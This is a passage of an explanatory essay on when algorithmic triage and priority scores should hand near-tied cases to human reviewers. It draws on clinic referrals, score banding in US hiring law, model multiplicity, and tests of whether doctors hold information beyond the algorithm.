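# Routing near-tied cases from algorithmic triage to human decision-makers

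## Priority scores and near ties

Triage is the sorting of people who need a service when the service cannot take everyone at once. Emergency department nurses decide who sees a doctor first. Caseworkers in a city with more homeless households than flats decide who gets a flat. Specialist clinics mostly triage patients using referral letters. In most health systems, a patient needs a referral from another doctor to see a specialist, and the specialist's team then decides how soon to see the patient, as Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*.

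Referral letters to the same clinic can differ greatly in urgency. A rheumatology clinic, which treats diseases of the joints and immune system, receives letters about patients who may soon lose their sight to inflamed arteries and about patients with worn joints who can safely wait for months. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, used five levels of urgency, with longest safe waits of one day, seven days, one month, three months and twelve months. Choosing a level takes time that a senior doctor could spend seeing patients, which is a large part of the case for giving the work to software.

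### Priority scores

A priority score is a number that an algorithm gives a case to show how soon, or whether, someone should serve it. The algorithm can be a short formula. The MELD-Na score, for example, estimates the chance that a patient with liver disease will die within three months, and transplant services use it to offer livers to the sickest patients first. Kidneys go first to those who have waited longest, as Segal notes in *Can algorithms make the rationing of care more equitable and just?* Other scores, such as the formula in *Managing surgical waiting lists through dynamic priority scoring*, combine clinical factors with time on the list, so a patient's score rises as they wait. New Zealand's criteria for elective surgery, described in *A systematic review of patient prioritization tools in non-emergency healthcare services*, relate the likely benefit of an operation to the resources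 available. In each case, someone decided which factors should count before any patient was scored.

Priority scores are also used outside medicine. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLMs Rank?* that American communities for many years ranked homeless households with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire-based score that has since fallen out of favour. Soonavala and Tracey (2025) report in *Algorithmic prioritization systems for homeless services must have human oversight* that jurisdictions across the United States use algorithms to help select who gets scarce housing.

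Newer scores come from machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The model in *Improving musculoskeletal care with AI enhanced triage*, for example, picks out likely cases of rheumatoid arthritis from referral letters. Patients with the disease had been waiting about as long as everyone else. They made up 13.1% of the first 61 patients in the clinic's actual order, and 45.9% of the 61 whom the model ranked highest. Of the ten studies of referral models that Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed, only one involved a model that staff used in a live hospital setting. But NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* sets out a plan to give all NHS App users access by April 2028 to an AI triage tool that directs patients to a suitable service.

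*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) pooled four studies of adult emergency department patients and found that the scores had an area under the curve of 0.874. This means that when one patient who became critically ill and one who did not were chosen at random, the model gave the first the higher score about 87 times in 100. That figure is an average over all such pairs, both easy and hard.

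A score that represents a probability is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, among patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 10% risk of death, about 10% die (*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*). A model that doubles everyone's risk is poorly calibrated but can still rank patients perfectly. Ashour and El-Banna found that studies of triage models often report calibration incompletely, so readers learn more about how well a model ranks patients than about whether its predicted risks are accurate.

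### A clinic with 20 places

Suppose a clinic receives 100 referrals a week and has 20 urgent appointments. An algorithm reads each referral and gives it a score from 0 to 100. For simplicity, assume the score is a calibrated percentage, so that about 70 of every 100 patients who score 70 need an urgent appointment. The clinic sorts the week's patients from highest score to lowest. The 20th patient scores 71 and the 21st scores 70. If the clinic follows the scores, the 20th patient gets the last urgent appointment and the 21st joins the ordinary waiting list.

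The cut-off is the score at which the decision changes. Here the supply of appointments sets it between 71 and 70. It would be lower with a 25th appointment or in a quieter week. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) describes a similar limit in fraud detection, where the cut-off depends on how many cases the investigators have time for, a number they may learn only when the cases arrive. People who fall below a cut-off like this may still need the service. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that more people often qualify than there are places. The clinic's 21st patient, for example, probably needs an urgent appointment but doesn't get one.

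Other cut-offs come from a rule about costs. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) work through the emergency version in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of needing emergency care. Sending the patient to hospital risks an unnecessary visit, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of such a visit. Keeping the patient at home risks a missed emergency, with an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. The two are equal when

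*p* = cost of an unnecessary visit ÷ (cost of an unnecessary visit + cost of a missed emergency).

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a wasted trip, the trip is worth making when the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the ratio is reversed, the cut-off rises to 10 in 11. Two doctors who agree about a patient's chances can therefore disagree about what to do because they weigh the two errors differently.

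A badly chosen cut-off can do as much harm as poor medical judgement. Yamin and colleagues re-examined an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, which had recognised only about 48% of emergencies. The model reportedly behind the product ranked the same cases well. When the researchers told that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. The cut-off explained much of the shortfall, but not all of it.

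### Three forms of near tie

A gap is the difference between two cases' scores, or between one case's score and the cut-off. A near tie is a gap too small to settle the decision by score alone. Near ties come in three forms, and whoever resolves them has to answer different questions for each.

**Two cases compete for one place.** Segal describes two patients who reach an emergency department together. One has trouble speaking and may be having a stroke. The other is barely conscious after a car crash and may be bleeding inside the skull. Both need the CT scanner now, and the doctor cannot determine who goes first just by following the rule of treating the most urgent patient first. The clinic's 20th and 21st patients are in a similar but less dramatic position, since whatever one gains, the other loses.

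Some systems compare patients in pairs instead of scoring them. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) prompts a language model to consider which of two patients is more urgent, and software can combine many such answers into a full ranking. But the answers may be inconsistent. For example, a model can put Ann before Bob, Bob before Carol, and Carol before Ann. Pokharel and colleagues count these cycles to measure a model's consistency, since the rank of a patient in a cycle depends on how the software breaks it.

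**One case lies close to a cut-off.** Suppose the clinic promised an urgent appointment to everyone who scored 70 or more, however many there were. A patient who scored 69 would miss out by a point, without competing against another patient. The question is whether this patient is urgent enough. If so, the clinic has to provide an extra appointment, but it doesn't take one from a particular person.

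**One case has two likely levels.** Suppose the algorithm sorts patients into Roberts's five levels of urgency. For one letter, it gives "within one month" a 41% chance of being correct and "within three months" a 40% chance, with the rest spread over the other levels. The near tie is now between two levels for the same patient, and the choice could add two months to the wait. Doctors face such near ties too. In 8 of the 20 referrals that Roberts had four rheumatologists sort, the experts concluded that either of two neighbouring levels was correct. In the test material that Yamin and colleagues reused, physicians agreed in 384 of 960 case versions that the patient needed prompt attention, but were unsure whether that meant the emergency department or a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

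The forms can overlap. The clinic's 20th and 21st patients compete with each other and also fall on either side of a cut-off, because the cut-off is the point where the appointments run out.

### The near-tie rule

Under the near-tie rule, the algorithm decides the clear cases and a person, called the reviewer, decides the near ties. The handoff band is the range of gaps that sends a case to the reviewer. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) study a general version of this rule with two cut-offs instead of one. The software rejects cases below the lower cut-off, accepts cases above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer.

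In the clinic the rule would work like this:

1. The algorithm scores all 100 referrals, and the software sorts them from highest to lowest.
2. The software counts down 20 places and finds the cut-off, between 71 and 70.
3. It marks a handoff band around the cut-off. Say the band runs from 68 to 73 (the right width is a question of its own) and holds eight patients, those in 17th to 24th place.
4. The 16 patients above the band get urgent appointments. The 76 below it go on the ordinary waiting list. No one reads their letters again.
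5. The reviewer, one of the clinic's specialists, reads the eight letters in the band and gives the four remaining appointments to four of those patients.

The handoff exists so that the reviewer can overturn the algorithm's order and see the patient with a 70 ahead of the patient with a 71. In the narrowest version, the band holds only those two patients, and the reviewer uses their letters to decide who gets the one appointment.

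A fixed cut-off, such as a promise to see everyone who scores 70 or more, doesn't set a number of places to fill, so the reviewer decides yes or no on each case in the band separately. When the software sorts letters by level of urgency instead, it passes on any letter whose two most likely levels have nearly the same probability, and the reviewer picks the level.

### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule has three premises and a conclusion:

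1. When the gap is small, the score does not settle the order.
2. A person can settle it better than the score can, or has a better right to settle it.
3. Having a person settle it is worth the cost.

So near ties should go to a person.

The first premise is that scores contain errors, so a one-point lead may be nothing more than error. Even an exact score may leave out something that matters to the choice.

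The second premise makes two claims, and a supporter of the rule needs only one of them. One is that a person can settle the matter *better*, meaning with better results. A reviewer might notice a detail in the letter that the algorithm missed, or telephone the doctor who wrote it. This claim relies on people and algorithms failing on different cases, so that dividing the work well can produce better results than using either alone. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested such a division on photographs of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and an algorithm 4%. Giving some images to the algorithm and the rest to doctors lowered the rate to roughly 3.5%. Part of the gain came from having several doctors look at each of their images, which they had time to do because they had fewer to read.

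The claim that people have a better *right* to decide rests on the idea that some choices belong to people, not on their making fewer errors. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Chang wants engineers to build machines that recognise "hard choices", in which the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par" and holds that nothing about the options themselves could justify flipping a coin between them. If some near ties are hard choices, a person may have a reason to make them even when an algorithm would do no worse.

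The third premise concerns the demands of human review. Reviewers could spend the time on other work, and patients in the band may wait longer for an answer. Supporters of the rule reply that it directs reviewers' time to cases where review can change the decision. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Garg and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about gathering more information. It argues that a lender with a limited budget for checks should spend it on applicants "on the margin", where another fact could plausibly alter who gets a loan. Muric and Minton likewise fix the number of cases that reviewers can take and look for the pair of cut-offs that makes the best use of them, assuming that reviewers never err. In the clinic, the specialist reads eight letters a week instead of 100. Whether those eight readings are worthwhile depends on which half of the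 second premise justifies them. If the justification is better results, the clinic has to weigh the specialist's time against the improvement in its choices, but if it is the right to decide, the clinic may have reason to use that time even when the choices are no better.

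## What a small difference in scores means

The near-tie rule is based on the premise that a small gap in scores does not establish which of two cases should rank higher. In the clinic, the 20th patient scored 71 and the 21st scored 70. Each score estimates the patient's true score, which is the percentage of patients in the same condition who need an urgent appointment. The further the estimates could be from the true scores, the weaker the one-point gap is as evidence that the 20th patient should rank higher.

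### Where scores go wrong

Some error comes from the inputs. Two family doctors can write different letters about the same patient, and if only one mentions a blood test that showed inflammation, the patient might score 74 from one letter and 66 from the other. Exam scores vary in a similar way. In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), a case about police promotions, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted that a candidate is unlikely to get the same score on a second sitting.

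More error comes from limited training data. A model is trained on one set of past patients, and a different set would have produced a different model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show how large this effect can be in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*. They built one model of the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack from the records of 40,830 patients, and another from a random 500 of them. They then rebuilt each model 10,000 times on resampled data, a technique called bootstrapping, and compared the resulting risk estimates for the same five people. The model built on 500 patients gave one person a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. Any model's estimates are also less certain for people with rare combinations of characteristics, because the training data include few people like them.

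A score can also be an accurate measure of the wrong thing. Suppose the clinic's developers trained the algorithm to predict which patients specialists had marked as urgent in the past. If the specialists tended to overlook a certain disease, patients with that disease would score too low, and more records of the same kind would not fix this. Hiring tests have a similar problem. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (1998) point out in *A New Procedure for Computing Equivalence Bands in Personnel Selection* that few such tests explain more than a quarter of the variation in what they are meant to predict. Two applicants with almost the same score can therefore perform very differently once hired.

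### Equally good models that disagree

Even with perfect letters and a fixed set of training data, developers still have to choose a type of model. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that choice. They built five types of model from the same six facts about each of 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. Three of the models ranked patients equally well, with an area under the curve of 0.84. But for one patient, two of these models estimated the risk of a clot at about 1% and the third at 2.8%. Doctors commonly use a cut-off of 2%, so this patient would fall above or below it depending on the model.

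Large disagreements did not always matter. The five models' estimates of another patient's risk ranged from 3% to 37%, but all were above the cut-off. Poor calibration caused only some of the disagreement. At the 2% cut-off, one well-calibrated model caught 98% of the clots and another caught 82%, though the second raised far fewer false alarms.

Researchers call a collection of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set. The models may differ only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance steps in training. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) warns that relying on any single medical model lets the seed determine some patients' predictions. According to a review of earlier work in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), predictions vary most near decision boundaries, and the variation disproportionately affects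 people from minority groups. The choice of model is therefore most likely to change the outcome in cases that are nearly tied at a cut-off.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared many similarly accurate models of whether prisoners would reoffend and found that the models agreed about individuals far more often than the theoretical worst case suggests. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* used health records and found that many models gave individuals very different probabilities but still agreed on the classification for more than 70% of patients. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found less disagreement within sets of more accurate models.

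A clinic can measure the problem by training, say, 20 equally good models and counting how many rank the 20th patient ahead of the 21st. If only 11 do, the order depends heavily on which model the clinic happened to buy. If all 20 do, the order doesn't depend on the choice of model, but it could still be wrong. *Allocation Multiplicity* argues that biases in the recorded facts and training data can lead every good model to rate the same qualified people as risky.

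### A known risk and an uncertain score

A score of 50 can reflect two very different states of knowledge. Suppose the clinic has records of 10,000 past patients whose letters matched a new patient's in every respect the algorithm can use, and 5,000 of them needed an urgent appointment. The clinic then knows the risk for such patients about as well as anyone could. More records of the same kind won't reveal which half the new patient belongs to, but a new fact about the patient might.

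Another patient's score of 50 might come from only four similar patients, two of whom needed an urgent appointment. The true score could easily be 20 or 80. More records would help here, because the clinic is unsure of the risk as well as the outcome. Statisticians use "epistemic" for uncertainty about the risk and "aleatoric" for the uncertainty that remains when the risk is known.

The second kind can be very large. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) describe a census dataset that researchers use to test income predictions. In this dataset, 95% of people have a combination of recorded features that occurs among both high and low earners. No model could tell these high and low earners apart using those features alone.

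If two patients both have a well-measured risk of 50%, they are equal in risk on the facts available, and the clinic loses nothing on average by choosing either. If both scores are guesses, the patients probably differ in risk, and it may be worth finding out more. Chang's parity is different from both situations because it concerns how the options compare in value, and it could arise even if every risk were known exactly.

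A case is a near tie when its score is close to the cut-off or to another patient's score, so a case with a 50% risk is not necessarily a near tie. With the 9% cut-off for a trip to hospital, for example, a patient with a well-measured risk of 50% is a clear case for going.

When a risk is close to a cut-off, even the method used to summarise a model's uncertainty can change the decision. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 5% or more. The model's equation gave 5.1%, which favoured a biopsy, but the average of all the risks consistent with the data was 4.7%, which fell below his threshold.

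### The standard error of the difference

Suppose the typical error in one of the clinic's scores is 3 points, meaning that the errors have a standard deviation of 3. About two-thirds of scores would then be within 3 points of the true score. A gap between two scores contains the errors of both, so it is less certain than either score. The errors sometimes partly cancel, however, so the error in the gap is less than 6 points. When errors are independent, their squares add:

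standard error of the difference = √(3² + 3²) = 3 × √2 ≈ 4.24 points.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the clinic knows nothing else about the patients, the best estimate of the true gap between the 20th and 21st patients is the observed gap of 1 point, with a standard error of 4.24 points. One point is 0.24 standard errors, and about 59% of a bell curve centred there lies above zero. The patient who scored 71 therefore has about a 0.59 probability of having the higher true score. The same calculation gives the following results for other gaps.

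| Gap between two scores (points) | Probability that the order is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.88 |
| 8.3 | 0.975 |

The last row shows the conventional 95% test, which counts two scores as different only if they are more than 1.96 standard errors apart, or about 8.3 points here. If two patients had the same true score, error alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. The test is strict enough to treat a 5-point gap as a tie, even though the order is probably right.

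The probability that the order is right does not measure how much a mistake would matter. Because the scores are calibrated, always picking the patient with the higher score in 100 such choices would give only about one more appointment to a patient who needed it than always picking the one with the lower score.

The figure of 0.59 also depends on the assumptions. If the clinic knows that most referrals have true scores around 40, both patients' true scores are probably a little lower than their measured scores. The likely gap is then smaller, and the probability moves slightly closer to 0.5. If both letters come from a practice that exaggerates urgency, the exaggeration raises both scores and partly cancels in the gap. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors cuts the standard error of the difference to 3 points and raises the probability to 0.63. If the 21st patient has a rare disease and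 their score has a typical error of 8 points, the standard error of the difference rises to about 8.5 and the probability falls to 0.55.

Comparing a patient's score with a fixed cut-off involves only one error, the error in that score. Suppose the clinic has promised an urgent appointment to everyone who scores 70 or more. A patient who scores 69 has about a 37% chance of having a true score of at least 70. Riley and colleagues suggest this kind of calculation for individual patients. They write that doctors might have reason to gather more information if 60% of the plausible risks are on one side of the cut-off and 40% are on the other.

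All of this depends on the estimate of 3 points, which is easy to set too low. Bootstrapping, for instance, captures the error from limited training data but not the error from training on the wrong target. A clinic that chose the wrong target could carefully calculate the probability that two cases are in the right order and still be ranking them by the wrong measure.

### Chains of near ties and changes of scale

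Suppose the clinic calls any gap of up to 3 points a near tie. A patient who scores 72 then ties with one who scores 70, who in turn ties with one who scores 68. But 72 and 68 are 4 points apart, so the first and third patients don't tie. Unlike exact ties, near ties don't always carry over from one pair of patients to the next. The clinic could therefore link the most urgent patient of the week to the least urgent through a series of 2-point gaps, none of which it regards as meaningful.

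This means the clinic can't sort its patients into tied groups by small gaps alone. It has to fix the band to a reference point such as the top score or the cut-off, and wherever the band ends, someone will be just outside it. If the band runs from 68 to 73, a patient who scores 67 has no chance of an urgent appointment, even though they are only one point below a patient who does. That gap is the same size as the one that led the clinic to call in a reviewer.

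Whether a gap looks small also depends on the scale. Suppose one pair of patients has risks of 54% and 50%, and another pair has risks of 7% and 5%. In percentage points, the first gap is twice as wide as the second. But a clinic could instead use odds, which are the chance that a patient needs an urgent appointment divided by the chance that the patient doesn't. The odds differ by about 17% in the first pair and about 43% in the second. In log-odds, which many models use internally, the second gap is more than twice as wide as the first. Changing the scale doesn't change any patient's rank, but a band of fixed width would pick out different near ties.

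A 3-point band for near-ties can change meaning when a clinic changes its software. In Yusufujiang and colleagues' study, one type of model gave probabilities from 0 to 1, while another stopped at about 0.7. The probability that two patients are in the right order is a safer basis for a band, because stretching the scale does not change it. As part of setting the band's width, the clinic would still have to decide how high that probability should be.

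### Score banding in hiring

American employers and courts have argued over near ties for decades. Cognitive tests help to predict job performance, but hiring strictly from the top score down often excludes members of minority groups. Some employers had dealt with this by comparing applicants only with others of their own group, until the Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlawed the practice. In the same year, Cascio, Outtz, Zedeck and Goldstein proposed score banding, which treats applicants as equally qualified if the gap between their scores could easily be measurement error. Aguinis and colleagues give the formula for the width of a band:

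band width = C × standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability) × √2.

*C* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Reliability measures how consistent a test is, from 0 to 1. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 and the test's reliability is 0.96, the error in one score is 15 × √0.04, or 3 points. The band is then 8.3 points wide, as in the clinic. The employer chooses among candidates within the band on other grounds, such as experience.

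Bands can be fixed or sliding. Suppose the top score is 100 and the band is 8 points wide. With a fixed band, the employer treats everyone from 92 to 100 alike and turns to lower scores only when no one is left in that group. A sliding band moves down whenever the employer hires the top scorer. If the next-highest score is 98, the band then runs from 90 to 98.

San Francisco proposed sliding bands after its 1989 police promotion exams. It planned to fill 100 posts in strict order of score and another 15 by banding. The band for sergeants was 4 points wide and included 52 of 747 candidates. By the Ninth Circuit's account, the city multiplied the error of a single score by 1.96 and left out the √2. Including it would have widened the band to about 5.7 points. The city first wanted to use race as the only criterion within a band. A district court rejected that, and the city added professional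 conduct, education, and training and experience. The Ninth Circuit approved the revised plan.

Later rulings limited the practice. In the Seventh Circuit's *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), Judge Posner compared banding to letter grades and called it a way of "eliminating meaningless gradations". He suggested that on a 200-question exam, the difference in skill between someone who gets 200 right and someone who gets 199 may be trivial. But he added that a city that adopted banding to make lower minority scores look higher would be illegally adjusting scores by race. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court applied that limit to New Haven's exams for fire officers, holding that the city could not lawfully have introduced banding for that purpose after seeing the results.

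In another Chicago case, the fire department grouped applicants into bands, treating everyone who scored 89 or more alike and everyone who scored 65 to 88 alike. The city conceded that the cut-off at 89 disadvantaged minority applicants, and a judge found it unjustified. The appeal court, in an opinion quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2011), suggested that an employer might be able to justify hiring people who scored 100 ahead of people who scored 85, even if it could not justify putting 90 ahead of 88.

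Psychologists were also divided. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) collects answers to the same ten questions from supporters, critics and neutral observers. The best-known critic, Frank Schmidt, had argued in 1991 that all banding was logically flawed. Banding ignores large gaps inside a band but acts on tiny gaps across its edge, which is another case of the failure to chain. *Evaluating the Logical Critique of Banding* (1995) accepts that this inconsistency is real but replies that many other common ways of measuring and deciding share it. Any pass mark, for instance, separates people with almost identical scores. The reply seems right, but it shows only that banding is no worse than a pass mark, which doesn't give an employer a reason to add another arbitrary line.

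Banding also gives a test less influence the less reliable it is. *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* shows that when reliability is moderate or low, a band is likely to be wider than the standard deviation of the scores and to include much of the applicant pool. By the formula above, a 95% band is wider than one standard deviation when reliability is below about 0.87.

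A reliable test may still predict job performance badly, and the formula doesn't account for this. Aguinis and colleagues therefore proposed a method that starts with a band of performance ratings too close to tell apart, then finds the test scores that predict ratings within it. In an example with interviews scored up to 5, everyone who scored 4.19 or more fell into the top band. But with a test only weakly related to performance and an unreliable measure of performance, the band was 4.47 points wide, more than the full range of a scale from 1 to 5. After other researchers criticised the method, Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg recommended it only where employers have evidence of how well the test predicts performance, and the original formula elsewhere.

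The most important objection for triage is that the person with the higher score is still more likely to be the better candidate. Schmidt and other critics of banding raised it, and the San Francisco police union argued in court that two candidates who retook the exam would probably finish in the same order. The table above supports them. A 1-point lead is right 59% of the time and a 5-point lead 88% of the time, yet a 95% band treats both as ties. Two people whose scores fall within the same band may still differ in ability, so an employer who chose between them at random would, on average, hire slightly worse people than one who followed the scores.

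Supporters of banding can reply that employers don't have to choose at random within a band. In the San Francisco case, the district court heard evidence that considering other criteria within a band could make the best-qualified candidates more likely to win promotion. That is true only if the other criteria help predict who will do the job well. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a teaching summary of the debate, reports critics' worry that employers would fall back on subjective criteria and choose less accurately. It also reports that Kevin Murphy, one of the neutral observers, thought an employer who wants a diverse workforce would probably do better to make diversity one of its selection criteria.

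The same reasoning applies to the clinic. If the reviewer had only the two scores, the patient with the 71 would be the better choice, unless there were a separate reason to hold a lottery. But a one-point lead is easy to outweigh. If the 21st patient's letter mentions a symptom that the algorithm missed and that should have added 3 points to the score, the reviewer has good reason to reverse the order. If the gap were 10 points, the same symptom would not be enough.

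## Whether people can tell near-tied cases apart

In the clinic, the reviewer had reason to reverse the order of the 20th and 21st patients if a letter mentioned a symptom that the algorithm missed. The claim that people get better results on near ties depends on how often reviewers have such knowledge. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because a doctor who is less accurate than the algorithm over all 100 referrals could still know something useful about the eight in the band, while a more accurate doctor could have nothing to add about them.

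### A test for expert information

Cases are indistinguishable when no algorithm of a given kind can usefully tell them apart with the data it has. The simplest example is two patients with identical records. Any algorithm that uses only those records, however sophisticated, has to give both patients the same score. If doctors can still tell more often than chance which of the two will become seriously ill, they must be using information that isn't in the records, such as how a patient looks or answers a question.

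Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test. It needs records of what doctors decided and what happened to the patients afterwards:

1. Sort the patients into pairs with identical, or nearly identical, recorded facts.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the one the doctor made about the other. Count the errors again.
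4. Repeat the coin tosses many times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the doctors know nothing beyond the recorded facts, swapping their decisions between two near-tied cases will help about as often as it hurts. So if their real decisions beat almost every shuffled version, the doctors know something beyond those facts.

An expert can pass this test and still predict worse than an algorithm. Alur and colleagues imagine an outcome that is the sum of a recorded fact, an unrecorded fact and chance. The algorithm uses the recorded fact precisely. The expert sees both facts but judges each only as high or low, and does so inconsistently. (As a real example of inconsistency, they cite research in which judges gave longer juvenile sentences after Louisiana State University's football team lost unexpectedly.) With suitable numbers, the algorithm's predictions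 are closer to the outcome on average, even though only the expert's predictions reflect the unrecorded fact.

### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

The researchers ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors have to decide whether to admit these patients or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard aid for this decision, turns nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score doesn't account for blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask whether the patient takes them.

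A patient counted as needing admission if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition. The table compares the doctors' decisions with simple cut-offs on the score. Sensitivity is the share of patients needing admission whom each method admits, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom it sends home.

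| Rule for admission | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor decides | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate than every cut-off except the lowest. But accuracy gives an unnecessary admission the same weight as a missed bleed, and the doctors were clearly more worried about missed bleeds. The lowest cut-off is a fairer comparison because it had the same sensitivity as the doctors. They did slightly better than that cut-off, sending home 24% of the patients who didn't need to stay, compared with 19%.

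For the swap test, Alur and colleagues found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference to the number of errors, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need admission. The doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of those pairs. Choosing by coin toss would do that well less than once in ten billion attempts.

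This is strong evidence that doctors can separate some patients whom the score cannot, but weaker evidence that the clinic's specialist can. An emergency doctor who is unsure about two patients can admit both, and these doctors usually did. The specialist has one appointment left and must choose. The doctors had also already distinguished between the patients in each of the 44 pairs, and their success rate would probably be lower if someone else picked the pairs.

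The outcome also depends partly on the decision, because a patient has to be in hospital to receive urgent treatment there. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is greatly reduced in the hospitals they studied because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and because the records include later readmissions. The problem could explain the whole result only if nearly all the patients whom doctors wrongly sent home survived without being readmitted.

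A third limit is that the test shows only that doctors had information beyond the nine facts used in this score. A hospital could add some of that information to the inputs. For example, an algorithm that also used the patient's list of medicines might capture some of what the doctors knew.

The clinic could test its own specialists by giving them pairs of old letters with nearly equal scores and asking which patient proved to be urgent. If they are right 60% of the time, the clinic would need nearly 200 pairs in which exactly one patient was urgent to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that they do better than guessing. If each patient has a 70% chance of being urgent, only 42% of pairs will have exactly one urgent patient, so the clinic would need more than 450 pairs.

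### From information to better decisions

Exact matches are hard to find. When the same researchers sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the nine facts, they got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) therefore also grouped patients by score alone. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those just above and just below the cut-off for sending patients home. The patients near the cut-off correspond to those in the clinic's handoff band.

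Patients with the same score are indistinguishable to that score, but a different algorithm might separate them. The researchers' general definition covers a whole family of algorithms. A group of patients is indistinguishable to the family if, within the group, every algorithm *f* in it satisfies

|Cov(*f*, outcome)| ≤ α,

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the algorithm's predictions and the outcomes rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. The family they chose was all decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row. They divided the patients into seven groups that no such tree could usefully split further. The doctors' decisions still tracked outcomes within these groups, most strongly in the fourth.

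They also proved a lower bound on how much such information can reduce squared error, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the patient needed admission, 0 if not). Within an indistinguishable group, predictions based on the doctor's view have a squared error that is lower than the best algorithm's in the family by at least 4 × Cov(doctor's view, outcome)² − 2α.

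Suppose half the patients in a group need urgent appointments, and a specialist calls half of them urgent and is right 60% of the time. The covariance between the specialist's calls and the patients' actual need is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05, so using the calls reduces squared error by 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. A specialist who is right 70% of the time has a covariance of 0.10 and reduces the error to 0.21. Doubling the specialist's edge over guessing quadruples the reduction, so a specialist who is only slightly better than guessing improves predictions very little.

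Among the 724 bleeding patients the researchers set aside for testing, adding the doctors' judgement lowered squared error from 0.1442 to 0.1362, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% intervals ran from 0.1278 to 0.1609 without the doctors' judgement and from 0.1211 to 0.1541 with it, so the results are consistent with a modest benefit or none.

Averages over all patients could hide a benefit in one group, so the researchers also considered policies that treat the groups differently. For each of the seven groups, a hospital can admit everyone, send everyone home or let the doctor decide, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One of them leaves only the fourth group to the doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It cut the false positive rate, the share of patients not needing admission who were admitted anyway, from the doctors' 77.0% to 53.6%. Its sensitivity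 was 97.4%, below both the doctors' 99.7% and the 99% minimum in guidelines.

Among 1,000 patients, of whom 420 need admission, this policy would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions and miss about 10 more patients who needed admission. A hospital that thinks a miss is more than 14 times as bad as an unnecessary admission should reject it. The figures may also be too favorable, because the researchers compared the policies on the same 724 patients whose results they reported.

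The policy follows the doctors' decisions in the fourth group, so the whole fall in false positives came from the six automated groups. The fall is therefore more direct evidence for automating clear cases than for giving doctors the unclear ones. A more cautious policy automated only the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients, and admitted all of them. Its results matched the doctors' exactly because the doctors had also admitted all of those patients.

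### Reviewers who see only what the algorithm sees

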